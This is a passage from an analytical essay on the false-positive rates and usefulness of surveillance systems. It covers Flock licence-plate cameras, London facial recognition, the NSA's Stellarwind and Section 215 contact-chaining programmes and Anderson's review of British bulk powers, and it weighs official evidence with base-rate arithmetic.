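Matching number plates is simpler, since the cameras only have to read a few characters and look them up on a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. But police in Roseville, California, found that most of the alerts from their cameras, which are part of a network run by Flock Safety, were wrong. Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026) quotes a report by Business Insider, which had obtained hundreds of pages of police records.

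The Roseville Police Department reported that Flock's software sent it 1,427 alerts in 2023 and 2024 about stolen vehicles or vehicles linked to serious crimes. The software had misread the plate in 1,011 of them, or 71 per cent. Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026) describes one innocent driver whose plate repeatedly set off an alert for a stolen vehicle because the software read a 9 as an 8.

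Techdirt's headline is misleading because the 71 per cent is a share of alerts, not of all the plates the cameras read. If the cameras had read 50 million plates in the two years, a number chosen purely for illustration, only about one reading in 50,000 would have produced a false alert. Wanted cars are so rare that even a few misreadings that happen to match a listed plate can outnumber the correct alerts.

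Flock says that its cameras read more than 96 per cent of characters correctly in the best conditions. A standard California plate has seven characters. If each has a 96 per cent chance of being read correctly, independently of the others, the chance of reading the whole plate correctly is 0.96<sup>7</sup>, or about 75 per cent, so about one plate in four would be misread. Most of these mistakes do no harm, since the wrong number usually isn't on the list either, but a longer list would turn more of them into alerts.

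In its reply, Flock blamed the city's "particularly unique deployment". Roseville uses older hardware and has placed its cameras higher and farther from the traffic than the company recommends. The cameras also photograph only the backs of vehicles, because the city wanted to avoid recording faces. Flock said performance had since improved significantly, but the police disputed this. Flock's explanation is a reason not to apply the 71 per cent figure to other cities. It also suggests that accuracy measured in good conditions is a poor guide to how a system will perform on a particular street.

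Some false matches are deliberate. Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, quotes an explanation of why a search for "34 DTM" flagged a car with the plate "34 10 DTM". Police sometimes know only part of a plate, so they want an alert for any partial match, and officers are supposed to compare the full numbers before they act.

Roseville's figures do not account for outdated lists. The 416 correct matches are plates that the software read properly, but some of those vehicles may no longer have been wanted, in which case the precision was below 29 per cent. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that the Los Angeles police department's inspector general identified outdated lists as one reason why officers stopped innocent drivers.

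A different check is needed for each kind of mistake:

| Cause of the false alert | Example | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | A 9 read as an 8 | Compare the photograph with the listed number |
| Partial match | "34 10 DTM" flagged for "34 DTM" | Compare the full plate and the vehicle |
| Outdated list | A recovered car still listed as stolen | Ask the police force that listed it |

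Roseville requires a dispatcher to compare the photograph with the listed plate and ask the force that listed the vehicle whether it is still wanted. Officers must then look for the car, read the plate themselves and confirm the number with the dispatcher before they stop anyone. The department says none of the 1,011 misreadings led to a stop or an arrest.

### When human checking works

Human checking worked in Roseville because the reviewers had better evidence than the software's answer. A person can read a plate from a clear photograph and find out by phone that a car is back with its owner. German officials have a similar advantage if they can find a date of birth that was missing from the booking. In both cases the reviewer is unlikely to repeat the software's mistake, which is what makes any second stage of screening useful.

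Faces are harder to check by eye. The software picks out people who resemble someone on the list, so an officer comparing the two faces sees the same resemblance that caused the error. According to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, the London system wrongly flagged ten people. Officers did not stop four of them, but stopped and briefly spoke to the other six. Looking at the person was therefore enough in fewer than half of the cases, and officers needed a conversation, and perhaps an identity document, to resolve the rest.

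Reviewers have even less information for judging a match to a preset pattern. An official can confirm that a passenger's booking fits the pattern, but this only repeats the software's check. To find out whether the passenger is a smuggler, someone has to search the luggage or investigate further. The high rejection rate for watchlist alerts is therefore poor evidence that human review would work equally well for predictions.

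Reviewers also need time. Roseville's police had about two alerts a day to check. Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts* reports that Flock cameras in Oakland, also in California, produced more than 1.09 million alerts in 2025, or almost 3,000 a day. No force could follow Roseville's procedure for an alert every 29 seconds. Over 620,000 of the alerts were about stolen vehicles or plates, and officers reportedly left some stolen-vehicle alerts switched off because there were so many. Switching alerts off prevents false alarms, but the system then misses every target in that category.

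Los Angeles police policy told officers to try to verify an alert before stopping a car, but the inspector general found that they often did not. Some of the unverified stops were "high-risk", meaning that officers call for backup and air support and order the driver out of the car. The Institute for Justice (2026), a legal campaign group, keeps a growing list of wrongful stops in other cities. Roseville's procedure is safer partly because it involves several people, so an officer in a hurry cannot easily skip it.

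After frequent false alarms, reviewers may start rejecting alerts without checking them. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* reports that officers in Roseville learned to ignore alerts about an innocent driver's plate, which had a similar number to a stolen car's. This protected the driver, but officers could also have ignored a correct alert if the stolen car had driven past.

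None of the published figures measure how often reviewers reject a correct alert. The German government counts rejected alerts but not how many of them were about the right person, and the Roseville police checked their alerts only for misreadings. An agency could measure how often reviewers reject correct alerts and accept false ones by mixing in test alerts it knows to be correct or false, without telling reviewers which alerts are tests.

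Such tests matter most when the software is very accurate, because people tend to trust a machine that is usually right, which psychologists call automation bias. Roseville dispatchers who trusted every alert would be wrong seven times out of ten and would soon notice. London officers who did the same would be wrong about once in 180 alerts, and might work for months without seeing a mistake. South West Londoner reports that officers held a wrongly flagged man named Thompson for 30 minutes and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. Those documents were enough to reject the match.

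## Tracing contacts in bulk phone records: the American evidence

Watchlist matching can only find people the authorities already know about, whereas contact chaining looks for unknown accomplices among a known suspect's contacts. The United States has run three large contact-chaining programmes since 2001, and official reviewers have examined all three.

### How a chain grows

The *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), gives the best public description of the phone-records programme that the NSA ran under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act. Phone companies sent the NSA new call records every day, and the agency kept them for five years. The records did not include subscribers' names.

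Before searching the records, an analyst needed a phone number to start from, called a seed. One of 22 designated officials had to agree that there was a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with a particular terrorist organisation. For example, one intelligence report might indicate that a man had emailed a known terrorist to help with a plot, and another might give the man's phone number. Approval lasted a year, or six months if the NSA believed that an American used the number.

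The software then showed every number that had been in contact with the seed, along with the date, time and length of each call. This was the first "hop". The analyst could continue to the contacts of those numbers (the second hop) and to the contacts of those contacts (the third). The software blocked further hops.

PCLOB illustrated the growth with an example in which every number has 75 new contacts. The first hop reaches 75 numbers, the second reaches 75 × 75 = 5,625 and the third reaches 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875. The true total could be smaller, because friends tend to have friends in common. It could also be much larger, because a single call to a bank's switchboard would connect the suspect to thousands of customers. NSA technicians could remove such high-volume numbers before analysts searched the records.

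### Why the advantage fades with distance

A suspect's contacts are a much better place to look for terrorists than the general population. Suppose that the seed belongs to a terrorist, that every terrorist has five others among their 75 new contacts, and that innocent people have none. Taipale's imaginary test flags 99.9 per cent of terrorists and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The last column of the table shows how precise the test would be if an agency applied it only to the people at each distance from the seed.

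| Group screened | Numbers | Terrorists | Base rate | Precision of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop | 75 | 5 | 1 in 15 | 99% |
| Second hop | 5,625 | 25 | 1 in 225 | 82% |
| Third hop | 421,875 | 125 | 1 in 3,375 | 23% |
| Whole population | 300 million | 3,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

When the test flags a terrorist's direct contact, it is nearly always right, even though nearly all the people it flags in the general public are false positives. But each hop divides the base rate by 15, so most of this advantage is lost by the third hop.

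The assumptions are generous, since they connect 155 other terrorists to a single suspect. If the suspect belonged to an isolated cell of five who all phoned one another, the four accomplices would be in the first hop and the later hops would add only innocent people. The seed might also belong to an innocent person, because reasonable suspicion is a low standard. If only half of all seeds belonged to terrorists, the base rates in the first three rows would be half as high.

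Later hops can still help show how known suspects are connected. In one of PCLOB's examples, suspect A calls B, who seems unremarkable, but B's records show calls to C, another suspect. Contact with two suspects is stronger evidence against B than contact with one. An investigator who requested only A's records might never have looked at B's.

From 2012, the NSA's software automatically gathered all the records within three hops of every approved seed into a separate database called the "corporate store". The agency used about 300 seeds that year, so PCLOB estimated that the store would cover more than 120 million numbers. The NSA told PCLOB that it did not conduct pattern-based searches, but the court's rules allowed analysts to search the store without a suspicious seed and to apply the "full range" of their methods to it. A pattern-based search of the store would face almost the original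 problem of a low base rate, because even if all 3,000 of Taipale's terrorists were in it, they would make up only 1 in 40,000 of the numbers.

### Stellarwind and the FBI's sample of leads

The first of the three programmes, Stellarwind, began on 4 October 2001 on President Bush's authority and without court orders. Besides the interceptions that the press disclosed in December 2005, the NSA collected phone and email metadata in bulk. It then alerted the FBI to American phone numbers and email addresses that had been in contact with people the NSA associated with terrorism. The FBI called these leads "tippers". The most detailed account of what happened to them is the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), parts of which the government blacked out before publication.

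FBI agents usually looked up the number in databases, identified the subscriber and sometimes interviewed them. None of the agents whom the inspector general's staff interviewed could recall opening an investigation because of these checks. Interviews in Seattle showed that some innocent people received calls from suspicious numbers because their relatives abroad had no phone at home and called from local shops that sold prepaid phone service. The NSA may have been right that a terrorist had used a shop's phone, but many other people used it too.

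In January 2006, a month after the press disclosures, the FBI tried to measure how useful the leads had been. About 30 analysts spent a week tracing what had happened to a random sample of the leads received since 2001. They counted a lead as "significant" if it had helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspected terrorist or recruit an informant who could report on terrorists. Opening an investigation was not enough. A second analyst, and then the head of the unit, checked each lead that seemed to qualify.

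| What happened to the lead | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| Made a significant contribution | 1.2% |
| Field office reported a result, but not a significant one | About 49% |
| Field office reported no result | 22% |
| FBI headquarters never sent it to a field office | 28% |

The analysts counted every lead in the last two rows as a failure. This was probably reasonable for most of the 28 per cent, which headquarters had filtered out because they seemed unimportant. It was less reasonable for the 22 per cent, because the FBI did not require field offices to report results until October 2004. The analysts had considered phoning the offices to ask, but the FBI feared this would expose the programme. Among the leads with a known result, about 2.4 per cent were significant.

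The analysts also counted some leads that gave the FBI little new information. In one case, the field office was already investigating the person and already had the information, but its file described the lead as "very beneficial". The share of leads that uncovered an unknown terrorist must therefore have been lower than 1.2 per cent.

The study measured how much the leads helped the FBI, so we cannot calculate their precision from it or conclude that 98.8 per cent of them were false positives. A lead that correctly pointed to a suspect the FBI was already watching might contribute nothing, and a lead could count as significant because it produced a useful informant who was not a terrorist.

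The study contradicts Schneier's claim that every one of the NSA's tips was a false alarm. One of them led the FBI to someone with "definite ties to terrorism", who was arrested and pleaded guilty. If 1.2 per cent of leads had pointed to terrorists, a name from a lead would still have been 1,200 times as likely to be a terrorist's as a random name from Taipale's population. Whether that is good enough depends on how many leads there were and how much work each took, but the government blacked out the number of leads.

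A second FBI study, also in January 2006, found that none of the email leads the NSA had sent since August 2004 was significant. Many of the investigations were still in progress and some leads had only just reached the field offices, so it may have been too early to judge. How much the result shows also depends on the number of leads. If the true rate were 1.2 per cent, a batch of 100 leads would contain no significant ones about 30 per cent of the time, but a batch of 250 would do so only 5 per cent of the time.

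### Why officials still valued the leads

FBI executives concluded that Stellarwind was "of value", partly because of the 1.2 per cent. Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that a low percentage of hits was no reason to dismiss a programme, and that the FBI had to follow every lead to prevent another attack. A programme with a low hit rate can be worthwhile, but without considering what else the investigators could have been doing, this argument would justify following leads of almost any quality.

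Other officials described benefits that the sample could not measure. One said that a lead about a known suspect could "help move cases forward" by confirming who the suspect's associates were. In a document prepared for a Senate briefing, the FBI argued that successful investigations rarely depend on a single source, and that some plots may never have formed because its investigations disrupted them. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody can count plots that never formed, so the second cannot show whether the programme was effective.

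Members of the FBI team that handled the leads claimed they had helped identify unknown suspects, but could not name a case. Counterterrorism officials at headquarters called the programme "one tool of many", and none of those interviewed could name a significant investigation to which it had contributed substantially. Field agents were more critical, mainly because the leads came with so little detail about the suspected link to terrorism that they were hard to prioritise. The CIA also received reports from the programme but did not systematically assess their effectiveness, according to a joint review by the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009).

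The FBI also made little use of the NSA's judgment about which leads were strongest. The NSA rated each lead and apparently gave its top rating to only 5 per cent of those based on metadata, though the name of the rating is blacked out. Yet FBI headquarters ordered action on about half of the leads it sent to the Detroit and Seattle offices. Using software to rank people by priority, as Taipale suggests, saves work only if investigators follow the ranking.

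### The Section 215 programme

In May 2006 the government moved Stellarwind's bulk collection of phone metadata to court orders under Section 215. PCLOB reports that over the next three years the NSA sent the FBI and other agencies 277 reports containing about 2,900 phone numbers and other identifiers. A single chain could reach hundreds of thousands of numbers, so analysts evidently discarded nearly everyone they found, and most people within three hops of a seed were never the subject of an alert.

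The NSA did not publish a false-positive rate for this programme or either of the others, but the number of alerts puts an upper limit on it. If all 2,900 identifiers had belonged to different innocent Americans, the NSA would have flagged about one person in 100,000 over three years, a hundredth of the rate in Taipale's example. This limit does not show the programme's precision, which depends on how many of the 2,900 belonged to terrorists. It also leaves out people whose records an analyst looked at but did not pass on.

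PCLOB assessed the value of the bulk phone records by studying the government's best cases. After the Snowden disclosures, intelligence agencies had listed 54 "success stories" involving Section 215 or Section 702, 12 of them involving Section 215. The Board examined the classified evidence for each of the 12, asking what the phone records had contributed and whether investigators could have got the same results by requesting particular records from phone companies. It sorted the cases into seven kinds of success, which could overlap.

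| Kind of success | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helping to set priorities in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

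The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The government had chosen the cases it presented to show the programme's value, so they were probably among its best, which strengthens the finding. But a list of successes can't show how often the programme produced false alarms.

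The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego resident. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that his phone was indirectly connected to a Somali number that the NSA associated with the terrorist group al-Shabaab. The FBI had investigated Moalin several years earlier and closed the case for lack of information. It reopened the case, and in 2013 a court convicted him and three others of sending money to the group. Prosecutors did not accuse them of planning an attack.

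The NSA's tip prompted the new investigation, but the Board doubted that bulk records had been necessary. Moalin's number had already come up in other FBI investigations, so agents might have noticed it anyway, and the NSA could have requested call records for the Somali number. The Board conceded that ordinary methods might have been slower or less likely to find an indirect link.

Moalin's case also shows the difference between usefulness and precision. His number was presumably one of the 2,900 the NSA reported between 2006 and 2009, and the Board found no other that identified an unknown suspect. But some of the others belonged to suspects the FBI already knew, so the remaining 2,899 were not all false alarms.

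The more famous case was a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to him to ask about mixing explosives. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi and put him under surveillance, and he abandoned the plot after learning of it. Bulk phone records played no part in discovering Zazi, and contributed only a previously unknown phone number for an accomplice whom the FBI had already identified.

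### Whether the records could have prevented the 2001 attacks

Officials often argued that the programme would have helped to prevent the attacks of September 2001. In early 2000 the NSA was listening to calls to an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen. Some came from Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, but the agency didn't have the number he was calling from and so didn't know he was in San Diego. Bulk phone records would have shown where the calls originated.

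PCLOB replied that the NSA already knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked American phone companies for records of any calls to it. That would have been a search from a seed that did not require everyone else's records. The Board also noted that the CIA knew by early 2000 that al-Mihdhar had a visa to enter the United States, but failed to tell the FBI or put him on a watchlist. The case is good evidence for contact chaining, but much less so for bulk collection.

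The Board accepted that bulk records had three advantages over separate requests. Analysts could search them almost instantly, while a request could take days. The records went back five years, while companies had to keep theirs for only 18 months. Analysts could also see several hops at once across all the companies. However, the Board found no case in which these advantages had produced a result that could not have been obtained another way.

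The programme also gave no advance warning of the subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010. Three missed plots are too few to estimate the programme's sensitivity, but they show that people could plot attacks without any phone contact that analysts recognised as suspicious.

### The value of ruling out a link

In five of the 12 cases, the records helped only by showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no apparent American contacts. Intelligence agencies call this "negative reporting". It can save investigators a lot of work when time is short, and it might protect innocent people from being investigated.

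The weight of a negative result depends on how often the records would reveal a link if there were one, and nobody has published that figure. Suppose investigators think there is a 20 per cent chance that a foreign plotter has an American accomplice. If the records would reveal 70 per cent of such accomplices, finding no link lowers the chance to about 7 per cent. If the records would reveal only 30 per cent, because plotters often use encrypted apps or meet in person, the chance falls only to about 15 per cent.

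PCLOB thought this "peace of mind" had some value, but not enough to justify collecting every American's phone records. Medine (2014), the Board's chairman, told Congress in *Statement of David Medine* that a programme that does such harm to privacy "requires a strong showing of efficacy". A group of advisers appointed by President Obama had reached a similar conclusion a month before the Board, writing that the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks" (quoted by the Cato Institute).

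Two of the Board's five members disagreed with its recommendation to end the programme. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that its main benefit was having the records immediately available when needed, and that this might not become clear until the next large plot. Officials had compared the programme to fire insurance, and the majority replied that the programme's record gave little reason to expect more of it in future. The comparison also has a more basic weakness, because insurers know roughly how often houses burn down and what the policy will pay, while nobody could say how likely the programme was to stop an attack.

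Elisebeth Collins Cook thought the majority gave too much weight to whether the programme had stopped an attack. She considered the programme useful for confirming other intelligence, understanding terrorist groups better and helping investigators set priorities. She also stressed that people had looked at less than 0.0001 per cent of individuals' information. This figure probably refers to records, since 0.0001 per cent of Americans is only about 300 people, and the NSA reported 2,900 identifiers in three years.

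The dissenters partly agreed with the majority. Cook accepted that the government had not yet shown that the programme, as designed, justified its risks to privacy. Both dissenters agreed that the NSA should immediately cut the number of hops from three to two and keep records for three years instead of five. Brand believed that this would not make the programme less useful, which suggests that the third hop, by far the largest, had contributed very little. The Board did not oppose surveillance in general. According to PCLOB's *Oversight Reports*, its staff still consider Section 702 one of the country's most valuable tools.

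### How terrorism investigations began

The think tank New America started with terrorism cases rather than with the programme's successes, as the Board had done. In *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, published in the same month, January 2014, Peter Bergen and colleagues examined 225 people whom the United States had charged with terrorism since September 2001 and who were linked to or inspired by al-Qaeda or similar groups. They tried to establish what had first led the authorities to each person.

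Most of the cases began with a traditional method, such as an informant or a tip from the community. Bulk phone records collected under Section 215 played an identifiable role in starting at most 1.8 per cent of the cases. That percentage represents four people, the same number as were convicted in the Moalin case.

This 1.8 per cent is the share of people caught whom the leads had helped to find, so it isn't comparable with the FBI's 1.2 per cent, which is the share of leads that helped to catch someone. New America's figure is closer to sensitivity, but it leaves out terrorists who were never caught and plots abroad that never led to American charges. The study also relied on public information, so it could have missed cases where the government kept the NSA's role secret. The Board had access to classified evidence and reached much the same conclusion, which makes it less likely that secrecy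 hid many successes.

Neither study contains much information about false positives. A programme that helped to start very few cases could have raised very few alerts, nearly all of them correct, or it could have flagged thousands of innocent people.

### The successor programme

The USA Freedom Act of 2015 ended bulk collection under Section 215. Phone companies then kept the records, and the NSA obtained those within two hops of a court-approved seed. If each person had 75 new contacts, this would limit each chain to 5,700 numbers, compared with more than 420,000 under the old rules.

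The new programme produced even less than the old one. The Board reviewed it in 2020 and counted 15 intelligence reports, of which 13 contained information that the FBI already had from other sources. One of the remaining two led the FBI to check on a person and decide that no further action was necessary, and the other led it to open a foreign-intelligence investigation. In a statement attached to the review, members of the Board put the programme's cost at over $100 million over three years, which comes to more than $50 million for each report that gave the FBI new information.

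The records also contained errors, which kept recurring despite the NSA's considerable efforts to fix them. In 2018 the agency deleted all the call records it had obtained under the Act, because the companies had sent some that it had no authority to receive. It stopped using the programme the following year. Errors are especially dangerous in contact chaining, because one wrong digit could connect a stranger to a terrorist and bring all the stranger's contacts into the second hop.

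Another statement attached to the PCLOB review concluded that "the game is not worth the candle", but said a well-designed metadata programme might still succeed without some of the Act's restrictions. The Section 215 programme had run without those restrictions for nine years, collecting records of most Americans' calls and tracing contacts to a third hop, and the Board could find only one unknown suspect whom the programme had helped to identify.

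## The official case that bulk collection is useful

Critics of bulk collection often cite the Section 215 programme, which helped identify only one unknown suspect. Official reviewers with similar access to secret files have reached much more favourable conclusions about other programmes. In most of the successes they describe, analysts already had a name, a phone number or a tip, and used bulk data to learn more about it.

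### Looking back, finding associates and clearing people

The main argument for bulk collection is that it lets agencies look up a suspect's past communications. Suppose police learn in June that a man is planning an attack. If they tap his phone, they will hear only what he says from then on. He may have recruited his accomplices in March and not called them since. Nobody suspected him in March, so no agency could have targeted him then. Only records that someone was already keeping about people in general will show whom he called that month.

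Bulk records can also connect a suspect to phones that investigators don't know about. David Anderson, a barrister who was Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, gives an example from 2015 in *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016). GCHQ, the country's signals-intelligence agency, searched bulk records for new phones used by people it knew to be plotting attacks in Britain. It found one such phone, traced its contacts and uncovered a cell that had almost finished preparing an attack. The police stopped the attack in the final hours. GCHQ said the phones would not necessarily have looked suspicious individually.

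Agencies also use bulk data to rule people out. After terrorist attacks in France, GCHQ had to sort about 1,600 phone numbers, email addresses and other leads within days. Suppose 16 of them were real, and checking bulk records cleared 95 per cent of the innocent leads and kept 90 per cent of the real ones. Investigators would be left with about 79 innocent leads and 14 real ones, so precision would rise from 1 per cent to 15 per cent. Those rates are invented, but they show how bulk data could reduce false alarms from other sources. In 2014, someone phoned in a threat against a foreign embassy in London, and MI5, the domestic security service, used bulk phone records to identify the caller as a known hoaxer.

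### Whether software could replace bulk collection

In a January 2014 directive, President Obama asked his intelligence chief to look into alternatives to bulk collection, which led to the National Research Council's 2015 study. The Council's committee had nine members with security clearance, including specialists in data mining, counterterrorism and privacy law.

The committee concluded that nothing could fully replace bulk records for questions about the past, such as those about a newly discovered terrorist or a country that has begun to develop nuclear weapons. It considered three partial substitutes. Data from earlier targeted surveillance would help if it happened to include the right people. Phone and internet companies' own records would help if the companies had kept them and the agency could get them quickly. Other intelligence methods might fill some of the gaps, but the committee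 did not investigate all of them. It also warned that the alternatives could raise privacy problems.

This conclusion is almost a matter of logic, since no software can search records that nobody kept. It doesn't show how often old records make a difference. According to Anderson, the committee did not dispute the finding that Section 215 had contributed very little. The committee recommended tighter controls on how analysts use bulk data, partly to make audits easier. An agency would still hold the records under such controls.

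### Anderson's review of British bulk powers

In 2016 the British Parliament was debating the Investigatory Powers Bill, which would put four bulk powers on a clearer legal footing. The opposition and civil-liberties groups wanted an independent review of whether the agencies needed these powers, and the government appointed Anderson to conduct it. Liberty (2016), one of those groups, cautiously welcomed the decision.

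Anderson had about two months for the main work. Security clearance takes at least four, so his three recruits all had to have it already. Bob Nowill had been GCHQ's director of technology and engineering until 2005. Gordon Meldrum had run intelligence at the National Crime Agency, which uses the spy agencies' reports. Cathryn McGahey was a barrister who had challenged secret evidence on behalf of suspects. Nowill's and Meldrum's close professional ties to the agencies might have made them sympathetic, but an outsider would have struggled to question GCHQ about its technical systems.

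The agencies supplied about 60 detailed case studies. The team read intelligence reports written at the time, watched analysts at work and questioned about 85 officials, asking whether other methods could have produced the same results. But for four of the 13 case studies on bulk interception, the team had no chance during the review to see documents or speak to those involved, though Anderson or McGahey already knew something about two of them.

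The team also asked the agencies for internal documents about the value of the powers, including any that hurt the agencies' case. The agencies handed over a large number of unredacted documents, some of which described failures. These documents are better evidence than the case studies because officials wrote many of them to set their own priorities rather than to persuade a reviewer.

Anderson counted a power as useful if it made a "significant contribution" to an operation, even at an early stage, because successful operations nearly always combine several sources. His remit did not cover whether the benefits justified the loss of privacy. He wrote that success against crime could not by itself justify an intrusive power, since "that way lies a police state".

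### What he found for each power

| Power | What it allows | Use in 2016 | Anderson's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | Copying communications from cables, mainly to find people overseas | GCHQ, for just under half of its intelligence reports | Vital |
| Bulk acquisition | Obtaining call and message records from communications companies | MI5 and GCHQ, for about 5% of GCHQ's reports | Crucial in several fields, including counterterrorism |
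| Bulk equipment interference | Hacking large numbers of devices overseas | None | A good case in principle, but unproven |
| Bulk personal datasets | Keeping databases about large numbers of people | MI5, GCHQ and the foreign-intelligence service, MI6 | Very useful |

The percentages measure how much GCHQ relied on each power. They don't measure precision, since an intelligence report can be wrong or about someone harmless, and they don't show what GCHQ would have learned by other means.

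GCHQ searches intercepted traffic in two ways. In the first, which is much like watchlist matching, software compares messages on selected cables with a list of "strong selectors", such as suspects' phone numbers and email addresses. In the second, which can be close to a pattern-based search, analysts search a smaller number of cables with "complex queries" that combine several weaker criteria. Anderson reports that combining criteria considerably reduces the odds of a false positive, but he doesn't give the rate with or without combining them.

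One of Anderson's cases appears to be a success for pattern-based search. In 2009, after the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell in Britain, GCHQ looked for overseas links by searching communications data for behaviour typical of people planning an operation. It found an email address in contact with someone in Britain, which led to the discovery of a new plot and several arrests. Anderson was satisfied that GCHQ would not otherwise have found the members of this network, and that they posed a real threat of mass casualties.

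The case is good evidence that such searches can work. But GCHQ was following up a known cell, so it probably had some idea of where to look and what to look for. The published description also leaves out how many innocent people's accounts matched the pattern and how many similar searches found nothing.

Other successes came from narrowing down a list. MI5 used personal datasets to pick out one extremist from about 27,000 candidates. MI6 used them to confirm the identities of people named on 20,000 registration forms from the Islamic State group, many of which gave only partial details. In both cases analysts were trying to identify people they already had reason to look for, which is much easier than deciding whether a stranger is dangerous.

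The strongest figures concern cyber-defence. GCHQ said that bulk data had been necessary to discover 95 per cent of the cyber-attacks on Britain that the agencies had detected in six months. The figure excludes undetected attacks. Even so, automated screening is far better suited to finding malicious software than terrorist plots, because malicious software often leaves a recognisable trace that an engineer can check, and there are many examples to learn from. GCHQ was dealing with more than 200 cyber incidents a month.

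### The alternatives

Anderson's team asked why GCHQ needed a bulk warrant when it already knew the phone number or email address it wanted. GCHQ replied that foreign companies might refuse to help or take too long, and that the internet splits messages into packets that can travel by different routes. The team found this persuasive for targets overseas. In one case, kidnappers took several hostages in Afghanistan, and GCHQ located them within 72 hours. It then learned from intercepted messages that the hostages' lives were in immediate danger, and British forces rescued them.

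Within Britain, the agencies can ask phone companies for particular records, so the argument for a bulk database is mainly about speed. After the failed car bombings in London and the attack on Glasgow airport in 2007, MI5 used its own database to establish within hours that the same people were responsible. Separate requests to each company would have taken longer, while the police feared another attack.

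Anderson thought this advantage might not last. The government was planning a "request filter", which would let officials search several companies' records together without first copying them into one government database. The filter did not exist yet, and he doubted that it could match a single database, but he accepted that it might weaken the case for bulk acquisition.

Liberty argued that investigators could trace contacts from data they had gathered on known suspects. For example, they could find a suspect's new phone by checking bank records for the purchase. Anderson replied that this would be slower and might not reveal the phone. He also pointed out that contact chaining fails when a suspect switches to a new account with no link to the old one. Anderson had seen case details that Liberty had not, so Liberty could not test his answers against the same evidence.

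His claim that bulk data is often less intrusive than the alternatives is harder to assess. In 2014 MI5 used bulk records to produce a short list of numbers that might belong to a suspected spy's new phone, and then examined the calls made from each. All but one of the phones presumably belonged to innocent people. MI5 said that targeted requests for each phone's records would have been far more intrusive, but both methods involved looking at innocent users' calls. The comparison also leaves out the intrusion of collecting everyone else's records.

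### Why Anderson set the American findings aside

Anderson accepted the Oversight Board's conclusion that Section 215 had done little to protect the United States. But he argued that this conclusion did not apply to bulk acquisition in Britain, because the British power covered more kinds of data and allowed more kinds of search.

| | Section 215 | British bulk acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Communications covered | Phone calls | Potentially also texts, emails and internet calls |
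| Phone location | Excluded | Allowed |
| Permitted searches | Contact chaining from an approved seed | Wider analysis, with no seed required |
| Retention | Five years | One year |
| Scale of use | About 300 seeds in 2012 | 20,042 applications by MI5 in 2015 |

The first three differences are good reasons to expect more from the British system. Location records, for example, could help identify a phone that a suspect has never used to call a known contact. But dropping the requirement for a seed also brings back the problem of a low base rate, because analysts can search among people with no known link to a suspect.

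The figures for scale are not directly comparable, because MI5's 20,042 applications covered about 122,600 items of data, or around six each, whereas a single American seed could bring in records of hundreds of thousands of phone numbers.

Anderson also used a more generous test than the Board. The Board asked whether phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Under Anderson's test, confirming a known suspect's contacts or ruling out a line of inquiry could count as a success, and the Board had found several cases of both kinds under Section 215. Anderson and the Board may therefore have reached different conclusions partly because they used different standards.

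### Missing failures and secret evidence

As with the American success stories, the agencies themselves chose the British case studies. MI5 supplied 25 case studies for bulk acquisition, drawn from several years, but made more than 20,000 applications in 2015 alone. The cases show that bulk acquisition sometimes helped a great deal, but they don't show how often.

Anderson found that the agencies made "little attempt" to measure failures in bulk interception. Managers told him that if one search did not produce an answer, analysts would keep searching until they succeeded. An agency that works this way may record a success without counting the innocent people it considered along the way. The agencies also did not count failed searches of personal datasets, although they regularly reviewed whether each dataset was still worth keeping.

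Britain's interception watchdog recorded 57 errors in 2013 and 60 in 2014, across targeted and bulk interception. Most were technical or procedural mistakes, such as collecting too much data, intercepting the wrong address or failing to cancel a warrant. These figures are no substitute for a false-positive rate, because they would not necessarily include cases where an analyst followed every rule and wrongly concluded that someone was a terrorist.

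The evidence is secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the review. Anderson said he could give only a general impression of the evidence in public, and agreed with Liberty that some of the government's published examples were too vague to analyse.

Defenders can cite good evidence that reviewers with secret access do not simply endorse whatever the agencies show them. The Oversight Board had such access when it rejected the Section 215 programme. Anderson had found in 2015 that the government had not made a good enough case for requiring companies to keep records of people's internet connections. His team included a barrister whose job in other cases was to challenge the government's secret evidence, and every member agreed with his conclusions.

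They also argue that success rates are hard to define when an operation draws on many sources, and that publishing more detail would help terrorists avoid detection. An agency that can't credit a whole arrest to one database could still take a random sample of the people its searches identified and record how many turned out to be relevant. The FBI did something similar with Stellarwind's leads in 2006. A security-cleared body could publish the overall result without describing any case.

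Another dispute is whether bulk collection gives analysts too much data. William Binney, a former technical director at the NSA, told Parliament that it does, and that analysts lose focus as a result. David Wells, a former GCHQ officer, compared it to Google, which searches a huge collection and usually puts a good answer on the first page. Anderson agreed with Wells after seeing how GCHQ filters its data. The comparison works well for looking up a phone number. It works less well for finding an unknown terrorist, because an analyst can't judge a result at a glance as easily as someone using Google usually can.

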